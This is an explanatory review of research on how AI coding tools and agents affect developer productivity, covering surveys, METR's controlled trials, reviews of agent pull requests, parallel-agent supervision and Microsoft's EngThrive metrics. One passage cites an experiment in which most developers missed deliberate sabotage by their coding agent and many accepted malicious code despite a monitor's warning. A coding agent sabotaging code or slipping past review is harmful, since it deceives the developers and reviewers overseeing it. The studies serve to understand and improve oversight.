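Houck, Lowdermilk and colleagues surveyed more than 500 developers for *The SPACE of AI* and supplemented the survey with interviews and observation. Most respondents worked at Microsoft, with others from companies such as Airbnb, Meta and Netflix, according to Engineering Enablement's *The SPACE of AI*. Of those who regularly used AI, 90% said it made them more productive, and fewer than 3% disagreed that it helped in any of the SPACE dimensions. Collaboration had the weakest result, with just under half seeing an improvement and most of the others neutral.

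The paper's data probably predates its publication in 2025. *Launching DevEx into SPACE* (Houck, 2024) had already presented almost identical percentages from an unpublished survey of more than 500 developers. The survey answers probably describe autocomplete and chat, since synchronous agents only became common in 2025.

Afroz and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion after studying 415 software practitioners recruited through 56 open-source communities. They compared people who used AI often or always with those who used it sometimes, rarely or never. Frequent users scored slightly higher on every dimension except collaboration, where the medians were equal. But both groups' medians were in the neutral range on all five dimensions. Afroz and colleagues concluded that much of the apparent gain was "spurious", because effort saved in one dimension reappeared in another.

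The table compares the questions in the two surveys. The percentages for Houck and colleagues come from ITPro's *Microsoft says AI is finally having a 'meaningful impact' on developer productivity*.

| Dimension | Houck and colleagues: AI users who saw an improvement | Afroz and colleagues: one of the items, with frequent users' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Job satisfaction: 62% | My workload is manageable: 68.6% agreed |
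| Performance | Delivering value to customers or the business: 71% | Proportion of my tests that pass: 67.4% reported no change or a decline |
| Activity | Task throughput: 88% | Number of work items I close: 55.9% reported more |
| Collaboration | Communicating and collaborating with peers: 48% | Time spent in meetings: over 90% reported no change |
| Efficiency | Doing the job efficiently: 82% | Personal web browsing during work: about three-quarters reported no reduction |

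Much of the disagreement could come from these questions. If a developer has better conversations with colleagues but attends as many meetings as before, one survey would record a gain in collaboration and the other would record no change. The interviews by Houck and colleagues suggest that such developers exist. Managers reported fewer interruptions because developers took quick coding questions to AI, and one executive said that teams now spent more of their time together brainstorming.

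The performance questions have even less in common. Afroz and colleagues asked about lines of code changed, test results and the number of new API methods (ways for one program to call another) learned each day. None of these measures whether customers got anything useful, and lines of code would fit better under activity. Asking developers whether AI helps them deliver value to customers also has a problem, because many of them never see what customers do with their work.

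Adding the items together can also pull a score toward neutral. In the activity dimension, Afroz and colleagues treat more time spent writing code as positive. If AI writes the code and the developer therefore closes more tasks, the score for tasks rises while the score for coding time falls. The overall score was neutral even though nearly half of the frequent users reported making more commits.

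The samples differ as well. The 90% in the Microsoft survey excludes anyone who had tried AI and given it up. Regular users made up 75% of respondents, so if nobody else had benefited, about 68% of all respondents would have become more productive. Microsoft's employees may also have had better access to AI tools or felt more pressure to approve of them. The open-source sample is also skewed, since 90.6% were men and more than four-fifths had over five years of experience.

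The evidence that effort moved between dimensions is also weaker than it first appears. Of the frequent users, 84.3% said that AI had not reduced the time they spent reviewing code, but this includes everyone whose reviewing time stayed the same, and a tool for writing code might not be expected to reduce it. More relevantly, 25.1% of frequent users took part in more reviews, against 9.8% of the others. Some respondents also described spending longer on colleagues' AI-generated code than the colleagues had spent producing it. These comments answered an optional final question that drew 206 responses, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

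Neither survey shows how much AI changed anyone's productivity. Houck found that daily users' agreement that AI improved productivity averaged 4.5, compared with 3.3 for people who used it less than once a month. People may learn to get more out of AI by using it often, or those who benefit may use it more. The comparison group in *The Fast and Spurious* has a similar problem, because it includes people who never use AI and would report that it hadn't changed their work.

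### Felt speed and measured speed

METR compared developers' estimates with the results of an experiment in early 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed bugs and features they wanted to work on anyway, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI.

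The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, most worked in Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial estimated this quantity:

S = (expected time with AI allowed ÷ expected time with AI disallowed) − 1

The developers predicted that AI would reduce their task time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had reduced it by 20%. The experiment estimated that AI had increased it by 19%. Outside experts were further off than the developers, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

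The developers themselves reported how long each task took, and the researchers had screen recordings to compare with the reports. A developer could report these times fairly accurately and still be wrong about what AI had contributed, because they could not observe how long the same task would have taken without it. Random assignment supplied that comparison. The developers' predictions for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a reasonable sense of which tasks would take longest.

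Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and reviewing the output. Some said that this took less effort, which may be why AI felt faster. Others noticed no difference in effort, and Becker and colleagues couldn't establish whether developers were giving up speed for comfort. But 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. They may have been right to like it even though it slowed them down, so a satisfaction survey and a measure of speed could give opposite results and both be correct.

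The 19% slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. Its 95% interval ran from 2% to 39%, the developers knew their projects unusually well, and the projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The models were also far weaker than current ones. The trial is still good evidence that experienced developers can be wrong about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down.

Developers in METR's study overestimated by about 40 percentage points, but that figure isn't a standard correction for other surveys. METR knows of no other study that compared a survey with a field experiment using the same people and the same measure. Subtracting 40 points from a 2026 survey would assume that people using much better agents overestimate by the same amount.

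### When developers won't work without AI

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, including 10 from the original trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. Among the returning developers, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. Among the new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include no effect, but METR believes the real benefit was probably larger.

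The main reason is selection. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. With AI, five would take nine hours each and the other five would take four hours each, an overall saving of 35%. If the developer leaves the second five out of the experiment, the measured saving will be only 10%. Randomly assigning the remaining tasks can't correct this, because the tasks that would show the largest benefit are missing.

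The experiment had other problems. METR had reduced the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others struggled to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. If a developer starts an agent, spends an hour on another task, and returns for ten minutes of review, it isn't obvious whether the task took ten minutes or seventy.

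These problems affect the agent users companies are most interested in, and METR expects them to get worse as agents improve. It is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work only with AI or only without it. The last option would stop developers from holding back individual tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part.

The refusals indicate that many developers strongly prefer working with AI, but they do not show whether the reason is speed, comfort or habit.

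### Three weeks of diaries and telemetry

Butler's trial collected both self-reports and activity data from the same developers. It randomly divided engineers who had not used Copilot into a group that received it and a group that continued without it. A third group consisted of existing users, who kept using it. For three weeks, everyone received a short daily questionnaire for rating their productivity and energy from 1 to 5 and describing their day. They submitted 1,235 diaries.

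People filling in a daily diary have to remember only a few hours instead of three months, and their entries can show differences between days that an average hides. Developers with access to AI reported using it in only 56% of their diaries. On other days, they were in meetings, answering email or working on files that Copilot handled badly. One developer complained that Copilot couldn't help with an unfamiliar codebase, but later found it useful for learning a new language.

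New users' attitudes toward Copilot improved. On the five-point scale, agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61, and agreement that the tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51. Trust did not change significantly, so a company that asked only whether developers liked the tool would have missed that they remained cautious about its code.

Butler used telemetry to compare how pull requests, code changes and time in development tools changed in the two groups, and found no statistically significant effect of Copilot on any of them. Yet many developers said that Copilot had saved them time, according to Engineering Enablement's *Findings from Microsoft's 3-week study on Copilot use*.

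METR's trial found evidence of an effect in the opposite direction from what developers believed, but Butler's failed to find an effect, so it is not a second demonstration that developers misjudge their speed. Three weeks may have been too short to learn the tool, and a quarter of the people in each group did not follow their instructions. For code changes, the study's statistical power was 0.06, so it had only about a 6% chance of detecting the effect the researchers were looking for. Developers could also have saved time on documentation or web searches and used it for something the logs didn't record. The trial also used an early version of Copilot.

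### Faster work and more valuable work

Even an accurate estimate of speed can exaggerate what a company gains from an agent. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. On three questions about the value of their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times its value without AI.

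The two can differ because people take on different tasks when AI makes those tasks faster. METR gives the example of someone who spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on their usual work, at their usual speed, and four hours using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the same output would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the person is 3.9 times as fast. But they would never have spent 120 hours on that website, and it may be worth very little.

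METR (2026) found the same problem when it estimated speed from records of agent sessions instead of asking people. Claude Code appeared to speed up the tasks it assisted with by a factor of 1.5 to 13 for seven of METR's technical staff. METR regards these figures as a loose upper limit on the staff's overall gain, partly because people choose to use agents where they help most.

Questions about value avoid some of this but are hard to answer. METR asked how many months respondents would have needed to produce last month's value without AI, and what fraction of that value they would have produced in the month without it. Someone who could have produced only half as much should answer two months, but respondents' answers to the two questions were often inconsistent. The median gain was 40% on one question and 100% on the other, so a company could change the productivity gain it reports by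 choosing the question.

METR had reason to think some answers were too high. Seven people gave estimates of at least ten times on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overestimated. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more realistic, or too pessimistic.

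The sample also limits the results, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and respondents included METR's own staff and contacts. Respondents also estimated that their value multiplier had been 1.3 a year earlier and would be 2.5 a year later. They gave these estimates in the same survey as the current one, so the figures show how people think their work is changing rather than a trend measured over time. METR hopes to survey the same people again and compare their predictions with their later answers.

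### Exhaustion, interest and skill

Companies need surveys more for well-being than for any other part of SPACE, but Farrag notes that researchers have hardly studied well-being in AI-assisted development.

Afroz and colleagues provide some of the little evidence available. More than 60% of both frequent and less frequent AI users said they felt exhausted. Frequent users were more likely to find their workload manageable (68.6% vs. 55.3%) and less likely to report losing interest in their work (46% vs. 59.6%). These items measure how people feel now, not what AI changed. Frequent use might make a workload more manageable, or people with manageable workloads might have more time to learn the tools.

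In the written comments, some developers were glad to stop doing repetitive tasks. Others found it tiring to check AI's output constantly, or said that managers now expected more from them because the tools were available. One felt faster than ever but was losing their passion for programming. Afroz and colleagues also cite earlier research by members of their team that links AI adoption to burnout through greater demands on developers.

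A count of completed tasks could rise in either case, and a log of late-night agent sessions doesn't show whether the cause was enthusiasm, pressure or a habit that is hard to stop. A company can ask employees about these directly, and should do so before and after it introduces an agent, because exhaustion may already have been common.

Surveys are less useful for detecting a loss of skill. *Agents That Teach*, a 2026 paper on how agents could help developers keep learning, cites a controlled study in which developers who used AI scored 17% lower on a later comprehension test than those who did the same tasks without it. Developers who delegated all the coding showed the steepest decline in skill formation. People can feel they understand code until they have to explain or repair it, so a company worried about deskilling should test comprehension instead of asking developers to rate their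 own ability.

Lost skill could also distort estimates of how much AI speeds developers up. Becker and colleagues point out that if developers get worse at working without AI, an experiment will show a larger benefit from AI even if they are no faster with it than before. Both the experiment and a developer's own estimate could then be correct about the difference between working with and without AI, but wrongly suggest that developers have become faster.

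### Which claims a survey can support

Open-ended survey questions can reveal effects that a company didn't know to measure. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI lets them do that they couldn't do before. Faster work on familiar tasks was the most common theme, at 45%, but 36.9% described work they previously couldn't do. Another 12.4% described new kinds of work, such as building and directing agents' tools. A pull request count wouldn't distinguish a routine fix from a developer's first working program in an unfamiliar language.

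Those percentages indicate which benefits came to mind when the question invited people to name one. They don't measure how much of Microsoft's work is new or whether it is any good. But they give the company something specific to investigate, such as whether developers working in unfamiliar areas can maintain what they build.

A survey can also support numerical claims about developers' answers. If a company asks a representative sample the same question every quarter, it can report that the share of developers who trust an agent rose from 30% to 45%. With a suitable comparison group, it may be able to attribute the change to better training or a new model. It can't infer from the increase that the agent's code became more reliable, because developers may have become less careful.

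Estimates of money saved are much harder to justify. If 1,000 developers say an agent saves them five hours a week, and the company values their time at $100 an hour, the apparent saving over 52 weeks is $26 million. The calculation assumes that developers know how long the work would have taken without the agent, that the work was worth doing, and that they spent the saved hours on something equally valuable. Surveying 10,000 developers would give a more precise average, but it wouldn't make these assumptions any more likely to be true.

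METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about the value employees produce, since they may judge it more realistically than the employees do. Managers can compare work across a team, but they may also rely on the same activity counts the company wanted to check. METR also suggests asking people how much money they would accept to give up AI for a month, then taking it away from some of them at random. The question in its own survey was only hypothetical, and the median respondent said they would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep access for a month. A few offered more than their entire estimated pay, but they might have reconsidered if they had really had to give up the money.

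## Code review, collaboration and uninterrupted work

When developers estimate how many hours an agent saves them, they leave out the hours that colleagues spend on its work. Other people often have to review the code and may have to repair it years later. An agent can also interrupt the developer's day with short waits and requests for help. SPACE covers these effects in its "communication and collaboration" and "efficiency and flow" dimensions.

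### One pull request and the people around it

Suppose an online shop wants to retry failed card payments, and a developer assigns the job to an asynchronous agent. The developer writes the issue, but a senior engineer has to add that the shop's bank blocks any card after three failed attempts in an hour, a rule that appears nowhere in the code. The agent works for 20 minutes and opens a pull request. A colleague reviews it and asks why the retries are only a minute apart. The developer passes the question to the agent, which lengthens the interval. A year later the bank changes its rule, and an engineer who had no part in the work has to find out why the code stops after three attempts.

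| Step | Who does the work | Metric that could record it | What the metric leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying | Developer and senior engineer | Number of handoffs | Time the senior engineer spends explaining |
| Waiting | Developer | Perceived ability to stay in flow | How long each wait lasted |
| Reviewing | Colleague | Review time; quality of reviews | Careful reading that produces no comments |
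| Correcting | Developer and agent | Rounds of revision | Whether anyone answered the reviewer's question |
| Maintaining | A later engineer | Onboarding time | Which earlier change caused the difficulty |

The work senior engineers do to guide agents is easy to overlook. Agents learn the conventions of public code in training but not a company's private rules, so experienced staff have to supply those rules, often by correcting one mistake after another. In *Knowledge Activation*, Bakal (2026) calls this an "institutional knowledge tax". Yahoo, where Bakal works, wrote such knowledge into 87 packages that agents can load. In a survey, 67 engineers reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week, though these estimates have the same weaknesses as self-reported speed.

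### Acceptance rates and waiting time

Many studies of how people review agents' code use AIDev, a public dataset that Li and colleagues compiled from GitHub. Its most used subset contains 33,596 pull requests that agents created in 2,807 fairly popular projects between December 2024 and July 2025. The agents are therefore well over a year old. Studies may also agree with each other only because they use the same pull requests.

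Projects accept agents' work somewhat less often than people's. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports merge rates of 76.8% for agent pull requests and 82.8% for human ones. Agents may have received different tasks, but *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which pull requests made with Claude Code had a lower merge rate than others from the same authors and projects. Rejection doesn't always mean the code was bad, since the paper also cites evidence that many rejected agent pull requests duplicated other work or that reviewers had abandoned them.

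Waiting times for agent pull requests vary widely. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) reports that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests merged within six minutes of opening. Those that drew a review or comment from a person or a bot took a median of 2.2 hours, so a single average would describe neither group well.

In projects with both agent and human pull requests, 9.6% of the agent ones and 2.9% of the human ones were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment. Some of these merges may have been careless, but in others the developer who launched the agent may have read the code before opening the pull request. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that agent pull requests merged faster in every quarter it examined, though the overall difference was negligible.

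Russo also estimated how much of the variation in waiting time lies between repositories rather than within them. The share is

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ² is the variance between repositories' typical waits and σ² is the variance among pull requests in the same repository. For agent pull requests it was 0.39, even after Russo accounted for the change, the agent, and features of the repository such as its popularity and programming language. For waits of several hours, a repository one standard deviation slower than average makes an agent pull request take about 2.8 times as long, and a human one about 2.2 times. If a company gives one agent to one team and a different agent to another, it could easily mistake the teams' habits for a difference between the agents.

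### How closely people review agents' code

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61% of agent pull requests in the AIDev data had no recorded review. But many of those projects may review few pull requests from anyone. In projects with both agent and human pull requests, 29% of the agent ones and 35% of the human ones had no recorded review. At least one person reviewed 30.1% of the agent pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones.

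The content of those reviews differed more. About 26% of human comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. A team that counts human comments as a sign of careful review would count these instructions too.

Reviews of agents' code also take more rounds. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Conversations averaged 1.76 comments when people reviewed human code and about 1.97 (11.8% more) when they reviewed agent code. Some of the additional rounds achieved little. In one 16-turn exchange, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of its work into a separate pull request. The agent replied that it would, then wrote that it couldn't create pull requests.

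*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers become less careful as they review more agent pull requests. For 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten, it compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Between the first and last tenth of reviews, comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over a similar period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

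Yu, Jia and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. But if the agents' code improved during those months, reviewers would have had less to comment on and more reason to approve it. The researchers had no measure of the code's quality, so they can't rule this out.

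Planting faults in code is a better test of vigilance, because the researchers know what reviewers should find. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage by their coding agent. Even when a monitor warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code. A colleague reviewing the finished pull request might be more suspicious than these developers, who were working with the agent themselves.

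More recent data suggests that fewer agent pull requests are now merged without human review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) draws on full pull request histories from another set of GitHub projects. The share of merged agent pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to around 14% by early 2026, about the same as for human pull requests. This doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence of habituation, because projects could be reviewing a larger share of agent pull requests while spending less effort on each.

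The result also depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of the agent pull requests, the only person who examined them was the developer who had launched the agent. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author.

### What practitioners believe is happening

Agarwal and colleagues couldn't explain from their measurements why review was changing, so they turned to what practitioners had written about it. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads and had an AI model label the claims in a sample of 3,100. They used the labels to build a map of 26 factors and 67 relationships between them. The map shows proposed causes, none of which they tested.

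The usual explanation is that agents produce code faster than people can review it, so reviewers skim, and those who spend most of their time reviewing lose the motivation to do it well. Practitioners also believe that agents' code is harder to judge because it looks polished. One said that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Others complain that nobody can explain why the code works as it does, so the reviewer has to work out what it is meant to do before checking whether it does that.

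These causes could reinforce each other. If reviewers skim this month's changes, they will understand the code less well next month and have more trouble spotting its faults. Michaela Greiler, a code review researcher, calls the result "code review surrender", according to LeadDev's *AI-coding agents spread through peer pressure, not mandates* (2026).

Practitioners disagree about whether automated reviewers help. Some believe these tools catch real faults and free people to think about design, while others find that they miss serious problems and raise false alarms. Opinions also differ on formal review policies. Requiring a person to approve every change would slow a team down, but requiring human approval only for risky changes might speed it up.

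A belief's popularity is poor evidence that it is true, especially since some of these documents come from companies that sell review tools and AI may have written others. Surveys give only weak support to one popular claim, that AI moves developers' time from writing code to reviewing it. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) asked developers at two times how AI had changed the time they spent on each task. On a scale where 3 meant no change, reviewing averaged 3.03 the first time and 3.15 the second. Only 8% of those who answered both times reported a shift toward less writing and more reviewing.

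*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about real and hypothetical pull requests. To be willing to review an agent's work, they wanted a limited change, a reason for it, evidence of testing, and a person who would respond to comments and look after the code once it merged. If these are missing, the reviewer has to do the work that the contributor skipped. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), which also surveyed 239 practitioners and probably draws on the same answers, found that most initially trusted agent pull requests less than human ones but reported similar checks for both. These findings are self-reported, and the AIDev records suggest that reviewers can be less careful in practice.

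### Waiting for one agent and supervising several

*Evolving with AI* (2026) notes that AI tools inside the code editor were supposed to reduce context switching, because developers would no longer have to leave the editor to search for answers. Agents have introduced a new reason to switch. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 engineers, designers and researchers who use agents daily. The participants found it hard to predict whether a task would take seconds or much longer. Ten often watched the agent work, which sometimes let them catch a mistake but often felt like wasted time. Eleven switched to other work and seven to their phones or social media, and some stayed away longer than they intended.

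Pu and colleagues built a side chat that let people discuss the task while the agent was running. In an experiment with 16 participants, the chat reduced the time they spent away from the task and made their attention feel less fragmented, but increased their mental workload. Measuring flow only by interruptions would have shown the improvement but not the added workload.

Many developers fill the wait by starting another agent. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people at Microsoft Research with extensive experience of running agents in parallel. Eight typically ran three sessions at once, and on average the group did about 45% of its coding with parallel agents. All 14 described extra work coordinating and monitoring them. Agents sometimes sat idle because nobody had noticed their questions, and developers forgot what they had asked each one to do. One developer found that letting agents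 do overlapping work in the same repository took longer than doing the tasks one after another, because the results had to be reconciled.

Developers who run more agents are interrupted more often. If each agent needs an answer every 15 minutes, a developer with one agent can do other work in between, but a developer with three is interrupted every five minutes on average. Companies sometimes estimate uninterrupted time from the gaps between meetings in people's calendars. A developer with no meetings and five running agents would score very well on that measure but might not get ten uninterrupted minutes all day.

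Better tools can make parallel agents easier to manage. Long and colleagues gave 16 developers short coding tasks with and without a dashboard that plans the work, summarizes each session and flags questions. With the dashboard, developers completed tickets at a 63% higher rate, supervised one more agent at their busiest, and reported less switching. They could run parallel agents in both conditions, so the 63% measures the benefit of the dashboard, not of parallel work. The developers did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at correcting the agents. A team using such a dashboard might therefore complete more work without getting better at catching mistakes.

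### How much time faster coding can free

For *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked 484 Microsoft developers in June and July 2024 how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities in the previous week. Coding took only about 11% of their time and communication and meetings about 12%, followed by debugging (9%), designing systems (6%) and code review (5%).

An agent that halves the 11% of the week spent coding would free 5.5% of the week, or 2.2 hours out of 40. Even an agent that wrote all the code instantly would free only 4.4 hours.

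Extra review can use up the time saved. The same developer spends about two hours a week on review. If colleagues also use agents and each change takes twice as long to review, the developer needs two more hours, and the saving falls from 2.2 hours to 12 minutes.

The 5.5% limits how much time becomes free, not how much code people produce. A developer who keeps coding for 4.4 hours could complete twice as many changes. That would free no time and give colleagues twice as many changes to review. Microsoft's engineers could therefore merge 24% more pull requests with command-line agents even if coding was only a small part of their week.

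The 11% figure is also uncertain. Only 8% of the developers invited to the survey completed it, and they did so during a Microsoft security campaign that may have changed their usual work week. Kumar and colleagues defined coding narrowly, as writing new features, and listed debugging, refactoring and writing tests separately. In the field study that Third Bit cites, coding took up roughly a quarter of the day, so halving coding time would free about 12.5% of the day.

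Agents can save more time if they do more than write code. If an agent investigates bugs well enough to halve debugging time too, it would free 10% of the week. Halving review time as well would bring the total to 12.5%. Tests, documentation and customer support tickets could add more, since each was a separate activity in the survey. This fits the evidence from releases, where human work at later stages limits the gains from faster coding.

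Developers want AI to help with this other work, within limits. *To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) asked 860 Microsoft developers where they wanted AI to play the biggest role and what they didn't want it to handle. They most wanted tools that detect problems earlier, but they wanted to keep control of the work they considered central to their craft, even where they thought AI could probably do it.

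An agent that takes over the coding could save developers time and still make their job less enjoyable. The developers in *Time Warp* wanted to spend about 20% of their time coding, nearly twice as much as they did, and less time in meetings. Those whose actual week was closer to their ideal were more satisfied.

### Faster merges and fewer questions

Merge time can fall because agents are submitting small, well-tested changes that reviewers can check quickly, or because reviewers have stopped reading the code. Slower merges are equally ambiguous. In *Habituation at the Gate*, reviewers' median response time rose from 3.9 hours in their earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones, yet they commented less. The pull requests probably spent most of the additional time in a queue. To interpret merge time, a team also needs to know what reviewers found and how often the merged code needed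 repairs.

When developers ask each other fewer questions, they may have become more independent, and they interrupt each other less, as managers told Houck and colleagues. But developers also learn from each other's questions, including those asked in code review. Zhong and colleagues found that 31% of reviewers' opening comments on human code were attempts to understand it, compared with 17% on agent code. The agents' code may have been clearer, or reviewers may have seen little point in asking an agent what it intended.

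If agents do the reviewing as well, even less knowledge may pass between people. More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments in the same data suggested improvements or pointed out defects. Human reviewers also explained conventions and referred authors to useful examples elsewhere in the project, though only in 4–6% of their comments. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that automated review threatens this informal mentoring. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues instead that agents can explain a change more fully than a busy senior engineer would, but concedes that teams may lose the conversations through which unwritten knowledge spreads. It suggests pair programming and formal mentoring as replacements.

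A count of messages or review comments can't settle this disagreement. A team could learn more by asking an engineer who didn't work on a piece of code to explain or change it. In the payments example, if the code or its documentation mentioned the bank's rule, it wouldn't matter that nobody had asked about the limit of three attempts. If only the senior engineer knew about the rule, the team would have a problem as soon as that engineer left.

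## Combining telemetry and surveys in one evaluation

Logs can show that code reviews are taking longer, and a survey can show whether reviewers feel overloaded. Before a company uses one to explain the other, it must check that both describe the same people over the same weeks. Microsoft has built a system for doing this, called EngThrive (short for Engineering Thrive), which covers tens of thousands of its developers. Houck, Bozarth and colleagues (2026), in *EngThrive*, present it as a way to put SPACE's principles into practice. Houck is also one of SPACE's six authors.

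### How to join the two sources

Development tools, calendars and survey software usually identify people differently. A code repository records a username, a calendar records an email address, and an incident system may record only the name of the service that failed. A company therefore needs a table that links these identifiers to people and people to teams, with the dates when each person joined and left each team. Without the dates, an engineer who changes teams in March will seem to have done January's work for the new team. Microsoft combines records from dozens of systems, including GitHub, its build tools and Outlook calendars, and can attach them to survey responses.

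The telemetry and the survey also have to cover the same period. DORA's survey questions, for example, cover the last three months. If a team gets an agent six weeks before the survey, its developers will have worked without it for about half of that time. The company can split its logs at the day the agent arrived, but each survey answer covers the time both before and after. It would be better to survey the team just before the agent arrives and again three months later.

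A company that joins its telemetry and survey records can find out where developers are dissatisfied as well as how many are. Suppose that after a rollout, the typical wait for a review rises from five hours to nine, and reviewers become less satisfied. If both changes happened in the same teams, the agent's pull requests may well be overloading the reviewers. If satisfaction fell mainly in teams where waits stayed the same, the cause is probably something else. EngThrive's survey also asks developers which barriers affect them most, such as unclear requirements or unreliable builds, so Microsoft doesn't have to guess the cause from the logs alone.

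Surveys can also correct estimates based on telemetry. Microsoft estimates how much time developers have for creating new value by taking their focus time, the time available for uninterrupted work, and subtracting time spent on incidents, failed builds, compliance and similar tasks. A developer with 25 hours of focus time who spends seven on such tasks has 18 left, or 45% of a 40-hour week. Developers also estimate this percentage in a survey. If they answer 30%, some of those 18 hours are probably going to work that isn't logged, such as answering questions from agents.

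Linking survey answers to logs creates a privacy risk. Microsoft's dashboards for organizations cover groups of at least 50 engineers, those for teams cover groups of at least five, and there are none for individuals. Microsoft argues that the measures describe systems, so asking whether one developer had faster build times would make no sense.

A minimum group size doesn't always keep individual survey answers private. Suppose five team members rate their satisfaction at an average of 4.0 out of 5, and the average falls to 3.5 when a sixth person joins. If the others gave the same answers as before, the total rose from 20 to 21, so the newcomer must have answered 1. A company can prevent this by combining small teams or delaying results until membership has changed more. It should also apply the minimum to the number of people who answered, since a team of eight may return only two surveys.

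Engineering Enablement reports that Jenna Butler, another of SPACE's authors, said at a 2026 panel that the researchers share general trends but don't let managers or directors see individuals' information. This protects developers and also helps keep their answers honest, since developers who expect their manager to read their answers are unlikely to admit that a new agent has made their job worse.

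### What EngThrive measures

EngThrive has three dimensions, called speed, ease and quality, and a check on well-being called thriving. Each has one or two main measures.

| Part of EngThrive | Main measure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Idea-to-Customer: time from the first planning of a feature until customers have it | Telemetry |
| Ease | Innovation Time Ratio: how much working time is left for creating new value | Telemetry, checked against surveys |
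| Quality | Pull requests per incident | Telemetry |
| Quality | Incident Mitigation Time: time from detecting a fault in a live service to bringing it under control | Telemetry |
| Thriving | Net satisfaction with tools, processes and workflows | Survey |
| Thriving | Bad Developer Days: days with too much friction | Telemetry |

Idea-to-Customer time includes the planning before the first commit, which DORA's lead time leaves out, so faster coding reduces it by a smaller percentage. If a feature takes 40 days from planning to customers, an agent that cuts two days of coding to an hour can shorten the total by only about 5%, unless it also shortens the other 38 days.

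Pull requests per incident is the number of completed pull requests divided by the number of incidents. A team with 200 pull requests and ten incidents scores 20, and a higher score is better. Houck and colleagues like the measure because it covers both progress and disruption. A low score can mean a team has too many incidents or too few pull requests.

The number of pull requests per incident is a weak measure of quality when agents write much of the code. If a team's pull requests rise from 200 to 300 and its incidents from 10 to 12, its score improves from 20 to 25, although customers experience 20% more incidents. Splitting every change in two would double the score without making the software more reliable. Houck and colleagues count this ratio among the outcome measures that AI leaves stable, but they also expect the meaning of a pull request to change. A company that uses agents should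 report the number of incidents separately.

A Bad Developer Day is a day when a developer experiences more than a set amount of friction. Microsoft counts excessive context switching, work on incidents, failed or slow builds, too little focus time, and compliance and security tasks as friction. It classified 52% of developer days as bad. Developers with three or more bad days a week were three times as likely to quit and produced 20% less code than colleagues with fewer. Another company can't use the 52% as a standard, because it depends on Microsoft's thresholds and Houck and colleagues expect each company to choose its own components.

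Bad Developer Days is part of the well-being check, but it doesn't measure how developers feel. A developer who works until midnight because five agents are still running could have a good day by this measure if the builds succeed and nobody interrupts. The satisfaction survey might reveal the problem, which is a good reason to keep both.

EngThrive also has no main measure of communication and collaboration. At the 2026 panel, Margaret-Anne Storey, another of SPACE's authors, recommended that companies make that dimension one of the first they look at. A company that uses EngThrive to evaluate an agent should probably add a question about code review, such as whether reviewers have enough time to do it well.

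### No gains at another dimension's expense

Houck and colleagues call their main rule "Do No Harm". An improvement in speed, ease or quality counts only if the other two don't get worse. If all three improve but thriving declines, they conclude that something is wrong with the change.

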